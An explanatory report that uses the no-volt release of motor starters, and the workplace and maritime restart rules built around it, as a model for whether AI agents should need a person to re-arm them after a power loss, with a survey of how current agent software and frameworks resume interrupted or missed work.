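# No-volt release as a model for restarting AI agents: should a person have to re-arm an agent after power loss?

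## How a no-volt release works and what it protects against

A no-volt release is the part of an electric motor's starter that disconnects the motor when the power fails and keeps it off after the power returns, until someone presses the start button. Workshops use them on table saws, router tables and dust collectors. Grizzly's *T33907 110V Magnetic Switch*, which provides this protection for motors of 2 to 3 horsepower, sells for $39.95.

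A no-volt release is usually fitted to stop a machine from restarting by itself when power returns. *Rotating machines*, wiring guidance from the British electrical supplier TLC Direct, describes the danger in a machine shop. When the supply fails, the machines run down, and the operators are likely to use the break to clean and service them. If a machine restarts by itself when the supply returns, the operators may still have their hands, brushes or tools among its moving parts.

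This accident can happen without a faulty machine or an unusually careless worker. The motor works properly before and after the outage, but its circuit can't detect that someone has reached into the machine while the power was off. The outage itself gave the worker time to reach in, so the timing is not bad luck.

One alternative to a no-volt release is to rely on people to switch the machine off. A lathe manual reposted at ManualsOnline tells the owner to move the switch to "OFF" in any power outage and leave it there until the main power is back. This works if whoever is at the lathe remembers to do it every time, possibly in the dark. A no-volt release uses the machine's wiring to keep it off when power returns.

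### The circuit, step by step

Most starters with a no-volt release use an arrangement called three-wire control. Eaton's *Basic Wiring for Motor Control* (2007), a refresher course for people who modify the company's starters, divides the starter into two circuits. The power circuit carries the motor's current through heavy main contacts. The control circuit carries much less current and feeds a coil, an electromagnet that pulls the main contacts shut. The coil and contacts together make up the contactor.

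Current in the control loop passes in turn through the stop button, the start button, the coil, and a contact on the overload relay (a device that opens when the motor draws too much current for too long), then returns to the supply. The stop button is normally closed, meaning it conducts until pressed, and the start button is normally open, meaning it conducts only while pressed. When the motor is at rest, the only gap in the loop is therefore at the start button.

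Pressing the start button completes the coil's circuit. The coil pulls in the main contacts and the motor runs. The same movement also closes a small auxiliary contact, called the holding contact or seal-in contact, which is wired across the start button. When the operator lets go, the start button opens again, but current still reaches the coil through the holding contact, so the coil stays energised and keeps that contact closed.

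Pressing stop cuts the current to the coil, so the main contacts and the holding contact open. Releasing the stop button does not restart the motor, because the open holding contact no longer bridges the gap at the start button. A power failure has the same result because it also cuts the current to the coil.

| Part | Motor running | Supply fails | Supply returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start button | Open | Open | Open until someone presses it |
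| Coil | Energised | Dead | Dead |
| Main contacts | Closed | Open | Open |
| Holding contact | Closed | Open | Open |
| Stop button | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Overload contact | Closed | Closed | Closed |

Only the power that the starter controls holds the "on" command in place, so losing that power erases the command. No component has to detect the outage, record it or select a response.

A no-volt release prevents an automatic restart only if the start button springs back, the holding contact opens, and the coil draws on the same supply as the motor. If someone tapes the button down, the coil circuit stays closed and the motor restarts when power returns. A holding contact that has welded shut has the same effect but is harder to notice. Eaton describes starters whose coil has a separate supply, such as one that runs a 480-volt motor but takes 120 volts for its coil from a different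 source. If only the 480-volt supply fails, the coil stays energised and keeps the main contacts closed, so the motor starts as soon as its supply returns. Powering the coil through a small transformer on the motor's own lines avoids this, because the coil then loses power when the motor does.

A no-volt release prevents only starts that nobody ordered, so it also gives no protection when a person presses start. *Standard Motor Control Circuit Primer*, from the American electricians' trade magazine EC&M, shows how to control one motor from several places by wiring the stop buttons in series, so that any of them stops it, and the start buttons in parallel, so that any of them starts it. Someone cleaning one end of a conveyor wired this way is at risk if a colleague presses start at the other end. TLC Direct adds that even a stop button that locks in the off position is no substitute for isolating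 the machine from its supply.

Some starters need more than one press to restart. In one ABB design, a separate undervoltage coil trips a manual switch when the supply is cut, and someone has to reset that switch before the "ON" button will work.

### The voltage at which it lets go

A no-volt release operates before the voltage reaches zero. IEC 60947-4-1 (IEC, 2000), the international standard for contactors and motor starters, set the limits. A contactor must close properly at any voltage from 85% to 110% of the rated voltage of its control supply. As the voltage falls, it must open fully somewhere between 75% and 20% of the rated value on alternating current, or between 75% and 10% on direct current. A coil rated at 230 volts AC must therefore be able to close the contactor at 195.5 volts, keep it closed until the voltage falls to 172.5 volts, and let it open fully by 46 volts. For equipment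 specified today, the figures should come from the newer edition, IEC's *Low-voltage switchgear and controlgear* (2023).

The standard allows a wide range of drop-out voltages, and real contactors fall in the middle of it. In the TeSys D range, most models with AC coils drop out between 30% and 60% of the control voltage, or 69 to 138 volts on a 230-volt coil, according to Schneider Electric's *What are the drop-out voltage limits for TeSys D contactors?*. Models with DC coils stay closed at lower voltages, with the smaller ones dropping out between 25% and 10%. A contactor manual from ABB (2015) gives single values instead of ranges, with closing at 85% and opening at 55%.

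Because the two thresholds differ, ABB's contactor stays as it was, whether open or closed, at voltages between them, such as 70% of the rated voltage. A mild sag in the supply therefore leaves the machines running, and the workshop hazard does not arise because nobody has seen a machine stop and reached into it. Once the voltage has fallen far enough to open the contactor, a partial recovery cannot close it, and with three-wire control neither can a full recovery.

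A very short interruption is enough to trip a no-volt release. According to a catalogue at Electrika, Eaton contactors stay closed through a near-total loss of voltage lasting up to 10 milliseconds, half a cycle of a 50-hertz supply, and drop out if it lasts longer. A flicker of the lights can therefore stop every machine in a shop, and someone then has to restart each one by hand. Some starters delay the drop-out to avoid this.

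### Two-wire control, which restarts by itself

The other common circuit, two-wire control, replaces the two buttons with a single switch that stays where it is put, such as a toggle, a thermostat or a float in a tank. While the switch is closed, the coil has current and the motor runs. When the supply fails, the coil releases just as it does in three-wire control, but the switch stays closed. When the voltage returns, the coil pulls in again and the motor restarts, even if nobody is present. Eaton cautions that this circuit does not protect people from that restart.

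*Motor Controllers*, an American training handbook, gives three-wire control two purposes, which are to cut the motor off when the voltage is low and to keep it from restarting when normal voltage returns. Two-wire control cuts the motor off but does not prevent the restart, because its "on" command is the position of a switch contact, which an outage does not move, whereas in three-wire control the command is a current, which stops when the power fails.

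Plenty of equipment should restart by itself when power returns. OpenTextBC's *Low-Voltage Release vs. Low-Voltage Protection*, a Canadian textbook for electricians, gives the example of a house after a power cut, where the lights come back on by themselves but the microwave beeps and waits for someone to press its buttons. Its more serious examples of equipment that restarts by itself are sump pumps, refrigeration and the ventilation of parking garages. A sump pump that stays off until someone restarts it lets the basement flood, and ventilation that stays off lets exhaust fumes collect. TLC Direct also exempts refrigeration and pumping plants from the requirement for a no-volt release. Whether automatic or manual restart is safer depends on whether the particular machine would do more harm by starting unexpectedly or by staying off unexpectedly, and in many cases safety rules make that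 judgement for the owner.

EC&M notes that the motor in a two-wire circuit restarts after an outage provided none of the switches has changed state in the meantime. The textbooks pass over how much this condition depends on the type of switch. A toggle switch stays where someone set it before the outage, so the motor restarts without any check that the setting is still right. A float switch moves with the water level, even when the power is off. If someone has bailed out the sump by hand during the outage, the float has dropped, the switch is open and the pump stays off. If the water has risen, the pump starts. Automatic restart on a float switch therefore depends on present conditions, but only on the water level, so the pump would start even if a plumber had a hand in the impeller.

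Automatic restart can also strain the electrical supply. Motors draw between 2.5 and 10 times as much current while starting as while running, according to EC&M, and the surge lowers the voltage for everything else on the line. In a shop with many motors on two-wire control, these surges all happen at once, when the supply has only just recovered. Three-wire control spreads them out as a side effect, because a person has to restart the motors one button at a time.

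### The overload trip is a different protection

Most starters also contain an overload relay, which is easy to confuse with the no-volt release because both stop the motor. The relay responds to current, whereas the no-volt release responds to voltage. The relay protects the motor from overheating and has nothing to do with power cuts.

The overload relay is also slower than the no-volt release, which acts in a fraction of a second. It has to be slow because a motor draws several times its running current at every start, and a relay that tripped at once would never let it get going. ABB's leaflet *DOL Starter Metal Enclosure to IP55* gives the times for a common class of relay. At 1.05 times the motor's full-load current, the relay does not trip. It trips within two hours at 1.2 times, within four minutes at 1.5 times, and in four to ten seconds at 7.2 times, which is roughly the current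 of a motor that cannot turn.

A no-volt release does not always stop a three-phase motor when one of its three supply lines fails. In Eaton's standard wiring, the coil sits across lines 1 and 2, so if line 3 alone fails, the coil still has its full voltage and the contactor stays closed. The motor keeps running on two lines and can overheat. The overload relay then has to stop it. The IEC standard requires the relay to trip within two hours at 1.15 to 1.32 times its set current, depending on the type of relay.

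After a trip, the relay has to cool before its contact can close again. On many relays a knob selects whether the contact then closes by itself or waits for someone to press a reset button. Springer Controls' *Automatic vs Manual Reset on Thermal Overload*, from an American supplier, warns that with automatic reset the motor can restart at any time without warning, and reports that more than 95% of the applications the company deals with use manual reset. Eaton notes that automatic reset does not restart the motor under three-wire control. The trip has also opened the holding contact, which stays open when the relay resets. Springer's warning applies to two-wire control, where the overload contact is the only one the trip opens. On a remote well pump, which Springer gives as a sensible use of automatic reset, the motor then overheats, cools and restarts repeatedly until somebody investigates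 why the water is running low.

British suppliers often sell no-volt release and overload protection in one box, though only the no-volt release has to do with restarting. Axminster, a tool dealer, has offered no-volt release switches with a user-adjustable overload, in ranges from 6 to 21 amps. This combination is called a TONVR starter. Rutlands' *NVR Switches* spells out NVR as "No-Volt Release", and TO probably stands for "thermal overload".

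### A warning about the names

The word "release" has opposite meanings in British and American usage. In British usage, a no-volt release keeps the motor off after an outage. American texts call that low-voltage protection, and they use "low-voltage release" for the two-wire circuit that restarts the motor automatically. Some American manuals call the two-wire circuit a "no-voltage release", which is almost identical to the British term. A reader who orders a part or copies a diagram by name alone may get a machine that starts on its own.

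Even the North American sources disagree on what is being released. For Eaton, the starter releases the motor when the voltage fails, so three-wire control provides low-voltage release as well as low-voltage protection. For OpenTextBC, the load is released to run again when the voltage returns. The same textbook gives "under-voltage release" as another name for automatic restart, whereas in the IEC standard an under-voltage release is a device that opens the contacts. It is safer to check what the motor does when the power comes back than to rely on the label. The rest of this report uses "no-volt release" in its British sense.

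### The same rule for an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop by software that lets it use tools such as email, payments or a command line. For example, in an agent that handles a small company's bills, the software passes the model its instructions and a record of the work so far. The model produces text that names a tool and its inputs, perhaps a search of the mailbox for new invoices. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the record and calls the model again, repeating until the task is finished or something stops it. Some steps only gather information, while others have an effect, meaning a change outside the agent's own memory, such as a payment, a sent message or a deleted file. Like a machine's turning blade, these effects are the reason for having the agent and also the way it can hurt someone.

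Agents, like motors, can stop unexpectedly. A server loses power, a program crashes, or an update restarts the computer in the middle of a job. Since a long task may represent hours of work, the software commonly saves a checkpoint, a record of progress that lets the agent continue after an interruption. For the bill-paying agent, it might show that eleven of thirty invoices have gone through and that the twelfth is next. The checkpoint is stored on disk and remains after an outage, like a motor switch that stays closed when the power fails. If the software resumes from the checkpoint automatically when the machine restarts, the agent is on two-wire control.

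An agent that resumes after a power loss poses a hazard similar to the one in the workshop. While the agent was down, the bookkeeper may have noticed that the bills were not going out and paid the twelfth by hand. The supplier may have withdrawn the invoice, or the owner may have found that it was fraudulent. The checkpoint contains none of this information, so an agent that resumes from it may pay the bill twice or pay a fraudster, even though it is working as designed.

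The proposal is to give agents a no-volt release. After any unplanned stop, an agent would come back disarmed: running and able to read and report, but without permission to cause effects until a person deliberately re-armed it, as a lathe operator presses start. This is milder than what happens to the lathe, which does nothing until someone comes, because a disarmed agent could use the wait to find out what had changed. It would still have to wait for a person, which is probably acceptable overnight for an agent that pays bills but not for one that does the work of a sump pump.

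## When safety rules forbid automatic restart and when they require it

Most safety rules forbid automatic restart only where the restarting machine could hurt someone. A smaller group, mainly for ships, requires it because the machines they cover would do more harm by staying off. The rules also differ in how much danger triggers the ban and who has to judge that danger. Anyone writing a similar rule for agents would have to decide both.

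### Saws and presses in American workplaces

According to Harrison's *Do your machines have anti-restart protection?*, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety agency, has explicit restart rules for two kinds of machine: woodworking machines and mechanical power presses.

*Woodworking machinery requirements*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, forbids automatic restart only on applications "where injury to the operator might result". The word "might" sets a low threshold, since nobody has to show that an injury is likely, but the employer still has to assess each machine. A table saw plainly meets the condition, while a dust collector with its fan in a sealed housing arguably does not, even if both machines have the same switch.

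The rule for mechanical power presses has no such condition. These machines use a heavy slide to stamp parts out of metal, and workers feed many of them by hand. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Mechanical power presses* requires every press to have a starter that disconnects the drive motor if either the power source or the control voltage fails, and only the start button may restart the motor. Because the rule covers both supplies, it excludes starters whose separately powered coil would let the motor restart by itself. The start button must also be protected against accidental operation, and Harrison suggests using a ring guard or a recessed button.

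On a press with a part-revolution clutch, which can disengage mid-stroke, restarting the motor does not bring the slide down. The clutch control has to switch itself off when the power or air pressure that engages the clutch fails. The clutch can engage again only when the normal supply is back and the operator uses the tripping control. After an outage, the operator therefore gives two separate orders, one to start the motor and one to make a stroke. On single-stroke presses with two-hand controls installed since August 1971, operators must also release all the controls before they can resume an interrupted stroke, so holding a button down throughout does not count as a new order. For an agent, the counterpart of an interrupted stroke is an uncertain effect, such as a payment that was under way when the agent stopped and may or may not have gone through.

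Regulators could probably leave out the injury condition because workers routinely put their hands between the dies of a press. The disadvantage of such a strict rule is its narrow coverage, which excludes hydraulic presses, press brakes and forging hammers, even though any of these could crush a hand just as badly.

### Machines without a rule of their own

OSHA (2005) explained in a letter that the woodworking rule applies at any voltage, including to light 115-volt tools, but that metalworking tools other than power presses have no explicit requirement. A restart rule can therefore cover a drill press when it drills wood but not when it drills steel, although the operator's hands are in the same place.

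Other rules and standards can still limit the automatic restart of metalworking tools. Employers generally have to use electric equipment listed by a recognised testing laboratory and follow the instructions that come with the listing, which may cover restarting. The letter also refers employers to industry standards for milling, drilling and sawing machines, and to NFPA 79, the American electrical standard for industrial machinery. Harrison quotes the 2007 edition of NFPA 79, which forbids automatic restart "when such a restart causes a hazardous condition".

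In an earlier letter, OSHA (1999) relied on the general duty to keep electrical equipment free from recognised hazards. It called automatic restart after a power failure a recognised hazard "under many circumstances", and in support quoted a National Electrical Code passage about overload relays that reset themselves. A relay resetting is a different event from a power cut, but the analogy is fair because in both cases a machine starts when nobody has ordered it to.

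State rules set different thresholds. The Michigan Administrative Code forbids woodworking machines to restart automatically after a power failure, whether or not the restart could hurt anyone, though it has separate terms for some machines on 110-volt lines. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Automatic Restarting* covers all motors and all shutdowns, whatever the cause. It forbids installing a motor that can restart automatically if the restart can injure people. Read strictly, it makes no exception for a motor that people need. An owner can still comply and keep the automatic restart by enclosing the moving parts so that nobody can reach them.

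A conditional rule also limits what a manufacturer can promise. A company asked OSHA whether its "Power Failure Release" option met the woodworking rule. OSHA (1984) replied that the product appeared to permit compliance, but that actual compliance would depend on how it was applied. Someone could alter or misapply a safe product and create a hazard the manufacturer couldn't control. A company that sells agent software with a re-arm button would be in the same position, since it can't know whether a customer will use the agent to sort photographs or to move money.

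Harrison's test is to cut a machine's power while the motor is running, let it stop completely, and turn the power back on. If the machine restarts, it has no protection. The same test would work on an agent, provided its payments and messages went to dummy accounts.

### Canadian and British rules that allow for both dangers

Rule 28-400 of the Canadian Electrical Code covers both automatic and manual restart. Burr's *Code Quiz* reproduces the rule from the Code's 26th edition. It requires motors to disconnect from the supply when the voltage falls too low, unless it is evident that staying connected creates no hazard. A motor must have low-voltage protection (a no-volt release) if automatic restarting is liable to create a hazard, and low-voltage release if it is "necessary or desirable" that the motor restart by itself.

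Burr illustrates both rules with a man cutting wood in his garage when the power fails. When the power returns, the lights and the sump pump come back on, but the table saw stays off until he restarts it. The pump and the saw have the same building, power supply, and owner, but the code's rules for them differ because the machines do different things.

The Canadian rule is less helpful for a machine that fits both descriptions, such as a sump pump with an exposed drive belt, because the rule does not rank its two clauses. The belt could catch somebody's fingers if the pump restarts automatically, and the house could flood if the pump stays off. The usual solution is to put a guard over the belt, after which only the second clause applies.

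Britain's wiring standard, BS 7671, weighs the danger of restarting a motor against the danger of leaving it stopped. *17th edition IEE wiring regulations*, a guide to an earlier edition, says that a motor needs a means of preventing restart, usually a relay, where restarting after a mains failure could cause danger. Regulation 552.1.3, in the 2018 text, makes an exception where failing to start after a brief interruption would be likely to cause greater danger. Limiting the exception to brief interruptions makes sense in a workshop, because the longer a machine stands idle, the more likely it is that someone has started cleaning it. BSI, the British standards body, lists the current version as the 2018 standard with a fourth amendment dated 2026, and a designer should check that version for the exception before relying on it.

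Hong Kong's *Factories and Industrial Undertakings (Electricity) Regulations* (1982) forbid automatic restart where "unexpected restarting" is likely to cause danger. The word "unexpected" is useful because a motor is less likely to injure someone if everyone nearby has been warned that it will restart.

### Machines that must restart by themselves

The clearest requirement for automatic restart applies to steering gear, the machinery that turns a ship's rudder. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Steering Gear* (1995) requires the control system and the power system that moves the rudder to restart automatically when electrical power returns, with no exception for a restart that might injure someone. The international regulation on steering gear, which Acts Online reproduces as an annex to South African law, requires the same of the main power units. The Canadian version from Justice Canada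 (2015) also covers the auxiliary units and requires an audible and visual alarm on the bridge when any unit loses power.

A ship that loses power keeps moving and may hit something, as the container ship Dali hit a Baltimore bridge in 2024. The rules therefore limit how long the rudder may be without power. On ships with large rudders, the Canadian and American rules both require an alternative supply that comes on automatically within 45 seconds. Restoring power that quickly would be pointless if the steering motor then stayed off until a crew member went down to restart it by hand.

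American rules also deny steering motors the overload protection that nearly every other motor has, because the regulators preferred a burnt-out motor to a rudder that stops working in the middle of a turn. A steering motor may not have a device that trips when it overheats, only an alarm that alerts the engine crew to the overload. The circuit breaker on an alternating-current motor's supply must be set to trip at no less than 175% of the current the motor draws when it cannot turn, so even a jammed rudder will not trip it.

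Fire pumps on land get similar treatment. The National Electrical Code normally requires large high-voltage motors to disconnect when overloaded, but EC&M's *NEC* describes an exception for motors, such as a fire pump's, whose stopping would create a greater hazard than letting them run until they fail. Solar365's *Motors, Motor Circuits, and Controllers*, a reprint of the 2008 code, has a related provision for motors that must keep running so that a process can shut down safely. These provisions cover overloads, not power cuts, but they also depend on whether a stopped motor is more dangerous than a running one.

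On ships, the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires fire pumps, elevators, steering gear and the auxiliary machines that propulsion depends on to restart automatically after a power cut, unless restarting would be hazardous. In that case, the motor must stay off until someone starts it. Other motors may restart automatically only under a further condition. Motors draw a surge of current when they start, which is one reason to keep the list short. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Motor Circuits Controllers and Protection* (2016) explains that a single generator must be able to supply the starting current of every motor that restarts by itself, and that a ship can manage this by starting them in sequence.

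The same rule does not require automatic restart for propulsion machines that the crew can restart from a central control station. These machines are just as important to the ship as the others, but restarting them manually takes little time because nobody has to walk to the machine first.

### Which is worse, an unexpected start or a failure to start?

These rules all weigh one harm against the other, and the table shows where each comes down.

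| Machine | When power returns | Who judges the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical power press, US | It must stay off until someone presses start | The regulator, for every press |
| Woodworking machine, US | It must stay off if a restart might injure the operator | The employer, for each application |
| Electric motor, Canada | It must stay off if a restart could create a hazard, but restart by itself where that is necessary or desirable | The designer or installer |
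| Ship's fire pump, US | It must restart by itself unless that is hazardous | The ship's designer |
| Ship's steering gear | It must restart by itself | The regulator, for every ship covered |

Leaving off a machine that must restart automatically causes harm that grows quickly, often before a person could reach it. The moving parts of such machines are also usually away from people. For example, nobody has reason to put a hand into a ship's steering gear during a blackout at sea.

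Steering gear is also suited to automatic restart because it normally uses what the American regulation calls followup control, in which the rudder moves to the angle the helm orders and stops there. The rules on restarting do not mention this. When power returns, the rudder follows the current position of the wheel, which a helmsman is holding, so the restart gives a person back control of the ship. An agent that resumes from a checkpoint instead carries on with an instruction from before the outage. The steering rule is therefore weak support for letting agents resume old work, however urgent, and better support for having them restart and ask for their current orders.

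Automatic restart on a ship also always comes with alerts to the crew. The American rules require an audible and a visible alarm in the pilothouse when the steering gear loses power, and a light there that shows when each steering motor is running. The crew does not have to approve the restart, but it knows that the power failed and that the motor is running again.

For the agent that pays bills, the comparison favours a no-volt release, because a late fee usually costs less than a wrong payment that can't be recovered. But an agent that monitors the temperature of a vaccine refrigerator and telephones a technician when it rises should restart by itself, because an unnecessary call wastes a few minutes, while missing a necessary one can spoil the whole stock.

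The regulators in the table set a single rule for a whole type of machine only where the danger hardly varies from one machine to the next. Agents vary a great deal, and the same software could pay bills in one office and monitor a refrigerator in another. A workable rule for agents would probably resemble the woodworking rule or the Canadian one, which leave the decision to whoever knows the job. Under any of these rules, that person has to decide before the power fails, because the wiring has to be in place by then.

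### The European machinery rules from January 2027

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Point 1.2.3 of its Annex III allows a machine to start only when someone deliberately operates a control provided for that purpose. The same rule applies to restarting after a stoppage, "whatever the cause", so it covers power failures, control software crashes and ordinary stops.

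The point makes an exception for machinery in automatic mode, which may restart without intervention as long as this does not lead to a hazardous situation. A packaging line behind locked guards could qualify. Someone has to establish that the restart is safe, so an agent would not qualify merely because its developer could argue, on a loose reading, that it is always in automatic mode. The regulation gives this task to the manufacturer, who must carry out a risk assessment before selling the machine.

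Before starting the machine, the operator must also be able to make sure from each control position that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent starting while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning first, and the people exposed must have time to leave or stop it from starting. Under the rules on emergency stops, releasing the stop may permit a restart but must not cause one.

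Point 1.2.6 covers the loss and return of power. The 2023 text, unlike the older directive, also applies it to a communication network connection. Losing or regaining either one must not lead to a hazardous situation. In particular, the machine must not start unexpectedly, its settings must not change in an uncontrolled way where that could be dangerous, and a stop command already given must still take effect.

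The addition matters for agents because many of them run on one computer and call a language model on another, and the connection can fail while both computers still have power. A motor's no-volt release would not react to that failure, and a rule for agents that copied it too literally would have the same gap. The European text has already closed that gap for machinery.

### Where AI fits in European law

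Some machines use AI to protect people, such as a camera system that detects a worker in a robot's path. These machines used to face two sets of technical requirements, those for machinery and those in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, changed this when it entered into force on 27 July 2026.

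EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the amendment moves machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's annex of other product laws. As a result, the Act's technical obligations for high-risk AI no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028 through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. In the meantime, manufacturers may rely on standards prepared for the AI Act to show that they comply. The basic machinery requirements, including those on restarting, apply throughout.

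These restart rules do not cover an agent that only handles data. The Machinery Regulation leaves information technology equipment to other laws, and a program that reads invoices and sends payments is not a machine. Such an agent also does not count as a safety component merely because it works inside a regulated product. The Digital Omnibus limits that term to AI whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and it expressly excludes systems meant only for automation or convenience. If an agent switches a conveyor on and off and also pays its electricity bill, the restart rules apply to the conveyor but not to the payment.

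The AI Act can still apply to a data-only agent if the agent is used for one of the Act's listed high-risk purposes, which include sorting job applications but not paying bills. Article 14, as adopted in 2024, then requires that the people overseeing the system be able to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The article does not specify who may restart the system, what they must check first, or whether the system may resume by itself after a power failure.

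## What AI agents do today when they are restarted

The restart rules for machinery do not cover an agent that only handles data, so what such an agent does after a power cut depends on settings at several layers. For the agent to resume work, the server has to switch on, the operating system has to start the agent software, the software has to reload its schedule, and any half-finished task has to continue from its checkpoint. If one of these layers waits for a person, every layer above it waits as well. If none does, the agent restarts automatically when power returns, like a motor on two-wire control.

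### The server and the operating system

Servers often have a setting that controls what they do when mains power returns. Lenovo's *Power Restore Policy* offers two choices for each server under a shared power controller. Under "Always off", the server stays off until someone turns it on. Under "Restore", the controller records whether the server was on or off before the outage and returns it to that state, with no person involved. Operators of round-the-clock services will usually want "Restore".

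That setting behaves like a toggle switch that stays where someone left it, except that the controller may miss a change made in the last minute before the power fails. If someone shuts a server down because its agent is misbehaving, and the power fails thirty seconds later, the server may come back on. The European machinery rules require a stop command to remain in effect after a power failure, which this setting doesn't guarantee.

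"Always off" is the closest equivalent to a no-volt release at this layer, but it takes effect only after a loss of mains power. If the agent software crashes or an update restarts the operating system, the server still has power, so the setting does not apply.

The next layer is the service manager, the part of the operating system that starts background programs. On a Mac, an owner can set up a program as a login item, which starts after someone signs in, or as a launch daemon, which starts as soon as the operating system loads. After an outage, an agent set up as a login item stays off until someone signs in, unless the Mac signs in automatically.

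*I Went Dark 1,500 Miles Away*, a blog post in the voice of an agent called FRED, describes an agent that stayed down after a power cut. The agent ran on a Mac Mini at home in Charlotte while its owner, Matt, was in Colorado. A carpenter flipped a breaker. When the power came back, the Mac stopped at its login screen, and the agent was down for hours. Matt had to ask his nephew to drive over and log in. Afterwards he made restarts automatic ("No human needed") by turning on automatic login and setting the agent's software to start at boot.

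The login screen had acted as an unintended no-volt release, and Matt removed it because he saw only the trouble it caused. He was probably right to remove it for an agent that writes investment briefs and runs security scans, since repeating such work does little harm. But the post ends with a checklist for anyone who runs an agent at home, and it has no step for finding out what the agent was doing when the power failed. Matt also set up remote access that starts at boot, which alone would probably have solved his problem and kept a person involved, because he could have started the agent from Colorado.

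### Scheduled tasks and missed runs

Once the agent software is running, it needs a rule for tasks that came due during the outage. Three widely used agents handle this differently.

Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, runs tasks that the user schedules within a session only while that session is open. When the user resumes the session, the software restores recurring tasks that have not expired, but it does not make up missed runs. It drops one-time tasks whose scheduled time has passed. A person is normally present when tasks restart, because someone has to resume the session.

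Claude Code also has one behaviour that closely resembles a no-volt release. A user can start a loop in which the model repeats a job at intervals it chooses, between a minute and an hour. If the loop is running in a background session and the next round comes due while the process is down, for instance after a crash, the loop stops. When the process restarts, a notice appears in the transcript, and the loop resumes only after the user replies and asks for it to continue. This apparently doesn't happen if the process restarts before the next round is due.

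By contrast, Anthropic's desktop app makes up for missed tasks automatically. When the app starts or the computer wakes, the app checks whether each task missed any runs in the last seven days. If so, it starts one catch-up run for the most recent missed time and discards the rest. The user gets a notification but doesn't have to approve anything. The documentation warns that a task set for 9 a.m. might run at 11 p.m., and suggests writing a time limit into the task's instructions.

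A catch-up run can still stop at a permission prompt and wait for an answer if the task needs a tool that nobody has approved. To avoid this, the documentation's advice is to run each new task once and select "always allow" at every prompt. An outage doesn't erase these approvals, so each one acts as a standing "on" command.

Anthropic also runs scheduled tasks on its own servers. In a comparison from May 2026, Anthropic said these cloud tasks persist across restarts and don't depend on the user's machine, so a power cut at the user's home doesn't affect them.

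Hermes Agent, developed by Nous Research, has the most carefully specified rules of the three. The company's *Cron Internals* describes a "missed-occurrence contract" under which every scheduled run either happens at most once or leaves a logged reason for the skip. The scheduler moves a job's next run time forward before starting it, so that a crash mid-job can't trigger the same job again at every restart. It restores the old time only if the crash came before the job could have had any effects.

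Hermes allows a late run a grace period of half the interval between runs, with a minimum of two minutes and a maximum of two hours. A daily job due at 9:00 counts as late if the server is back at 10:30 and as missed if it is back at 15:00. By default, Hermes runs the job once in either case, but an operator who expects downtime can switch off the catch-up run. If a recurring job comes due while paused, Hermes normally runs it once as soon as someone lifts the pause.

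Hermes treats outgoing messages more cautiously. If the program stops while sending a job's result, Hermes marks the outcome as unknown and never retries, so the recipient may miss a message but won't get it twice.

OpenClaw, the software behind FRED, keeps its schedules in a database, so they survive a restart. According to OpenClaw's *Scheduled tasks*, the software reschedules overdue agent jobs instead of running them immediately at startup, to avoid adding load while it reconnects to its chat channels. A ship similarly starts its motors in sequence to avoid overloading the generator. Nobody has to check whether an overdue job still makes sense before it runs.

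| Software | Schedule after a restart | Runs missed while it was down | Person needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, tasks in a session | Restored when the user resumes | Not made up | Yes, to resume the session |
| Claude Code, self-paced background loop | Stopped if a round came due | Not made up | Yes, to reply |
| Claude desktop app | Kept | One catch-up run | No, unless a tool lacks approval |
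| Hermes Agent | Kept | One run, by default | No |
| OpenClaw | Kept | Rescheduled | No |

All three makers have taken steps to avoid a burst of old jobs after an outage. They differ on whether a person should be present when work restarts, and the products meant to run unattended mostly assume that nobody will be.

### When a half-finished task resumes

A scheduled job starts from the beginning, while an interrupted one continues from a checkpoint. How it continues depends on the framework, the code library a developer uses to build an agent. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested five frameworks: LangGraph, LlamaIndex Workflows, CrewAI, pydantic-graph and AutoGen AgentChat.

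According to their documentation, agent frameworks differ in whether they repeat earlier steps when they resume. CrewAI's checkpoint feature is supposed to resume "without re-running completed work", and LangGraph stores the results of completed steps so that it can reuse them. In LlamaIndex, steps before a pause may run again, so developers are asked to make those steps safe to repeat. A developer who moves a payment step from one framework to another gets no warning that this behavior has changed.

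Khan's main tests use no language model. Each is a short program that takes the framework through saving, stopping and resuming with preset values, so a repeated payment can't result from a model's poor judgement. Khan caused crashes by raising errors inside the program and, in the harsher tests, by sending SIGKILL, an operating-system signal that ends a program immediately without letting it clean up. A real power cut can also destroy data that the computer has not yet written to disk.

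Khan also counted effects outside the framework. In the harsher tests, the "payment" is a line the step adds to a separate database. After the task resumes and finishes, there should be one line per step. A second line means the step happened twice, regardless of the framework's own records.

Khan killed a LangGraph process after a step had finished and the framework had saved its result to disk. When a new process resumed the task, the finished step ran again and the count went from one to two. The test task saves to disk five times, and Khan tried a kill after each save. Finished work ran again in all four cases where the task was still incomplete. According to LangGraph's documentation, this should not happen. It doesn't happen when a task resumes after a planned pause, so a developer who tests only planned pauses would never see the fault.

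CrewAI's failure is harder to notice. In Khan's test, the first step adds 1 to a counter and the second adds 10, so the correct total is 11. The second step crashed, and CrewAI resumed from the checkpoint saved after the first. The final total was 11, but the external record showed that the first step had run twice. CrewAI had reset the counter to its starting value and repeated the step. If the step had charged a card, the customer would have paid twice while the agent's records looked correct. An older CrewAI feature also repeats the step, but the total comes out as 12, so someone could notice the error.

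The other three frameworks did better, partly because they do less. LlamaIndex repeated earlier steps in only one of its two methods for waiting on a person, and its documentation warns about this. AutoGen leaves the developer to manage the saved state, and restoring the same state twice caused no extra effects. Pydantic-graph would not resume after a crash in the middle of a step, so it duplicated nothing but left the work unfinished. Its next major version removes the saving feature.

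Khan also killed processes that had already paused for a human decision. In all three frameworks that can pause this way, the approval request survived and the step ran once when the approval came, which is encouraging for anyone who wants agents to wait for a person.

### One approval, sixteen effects

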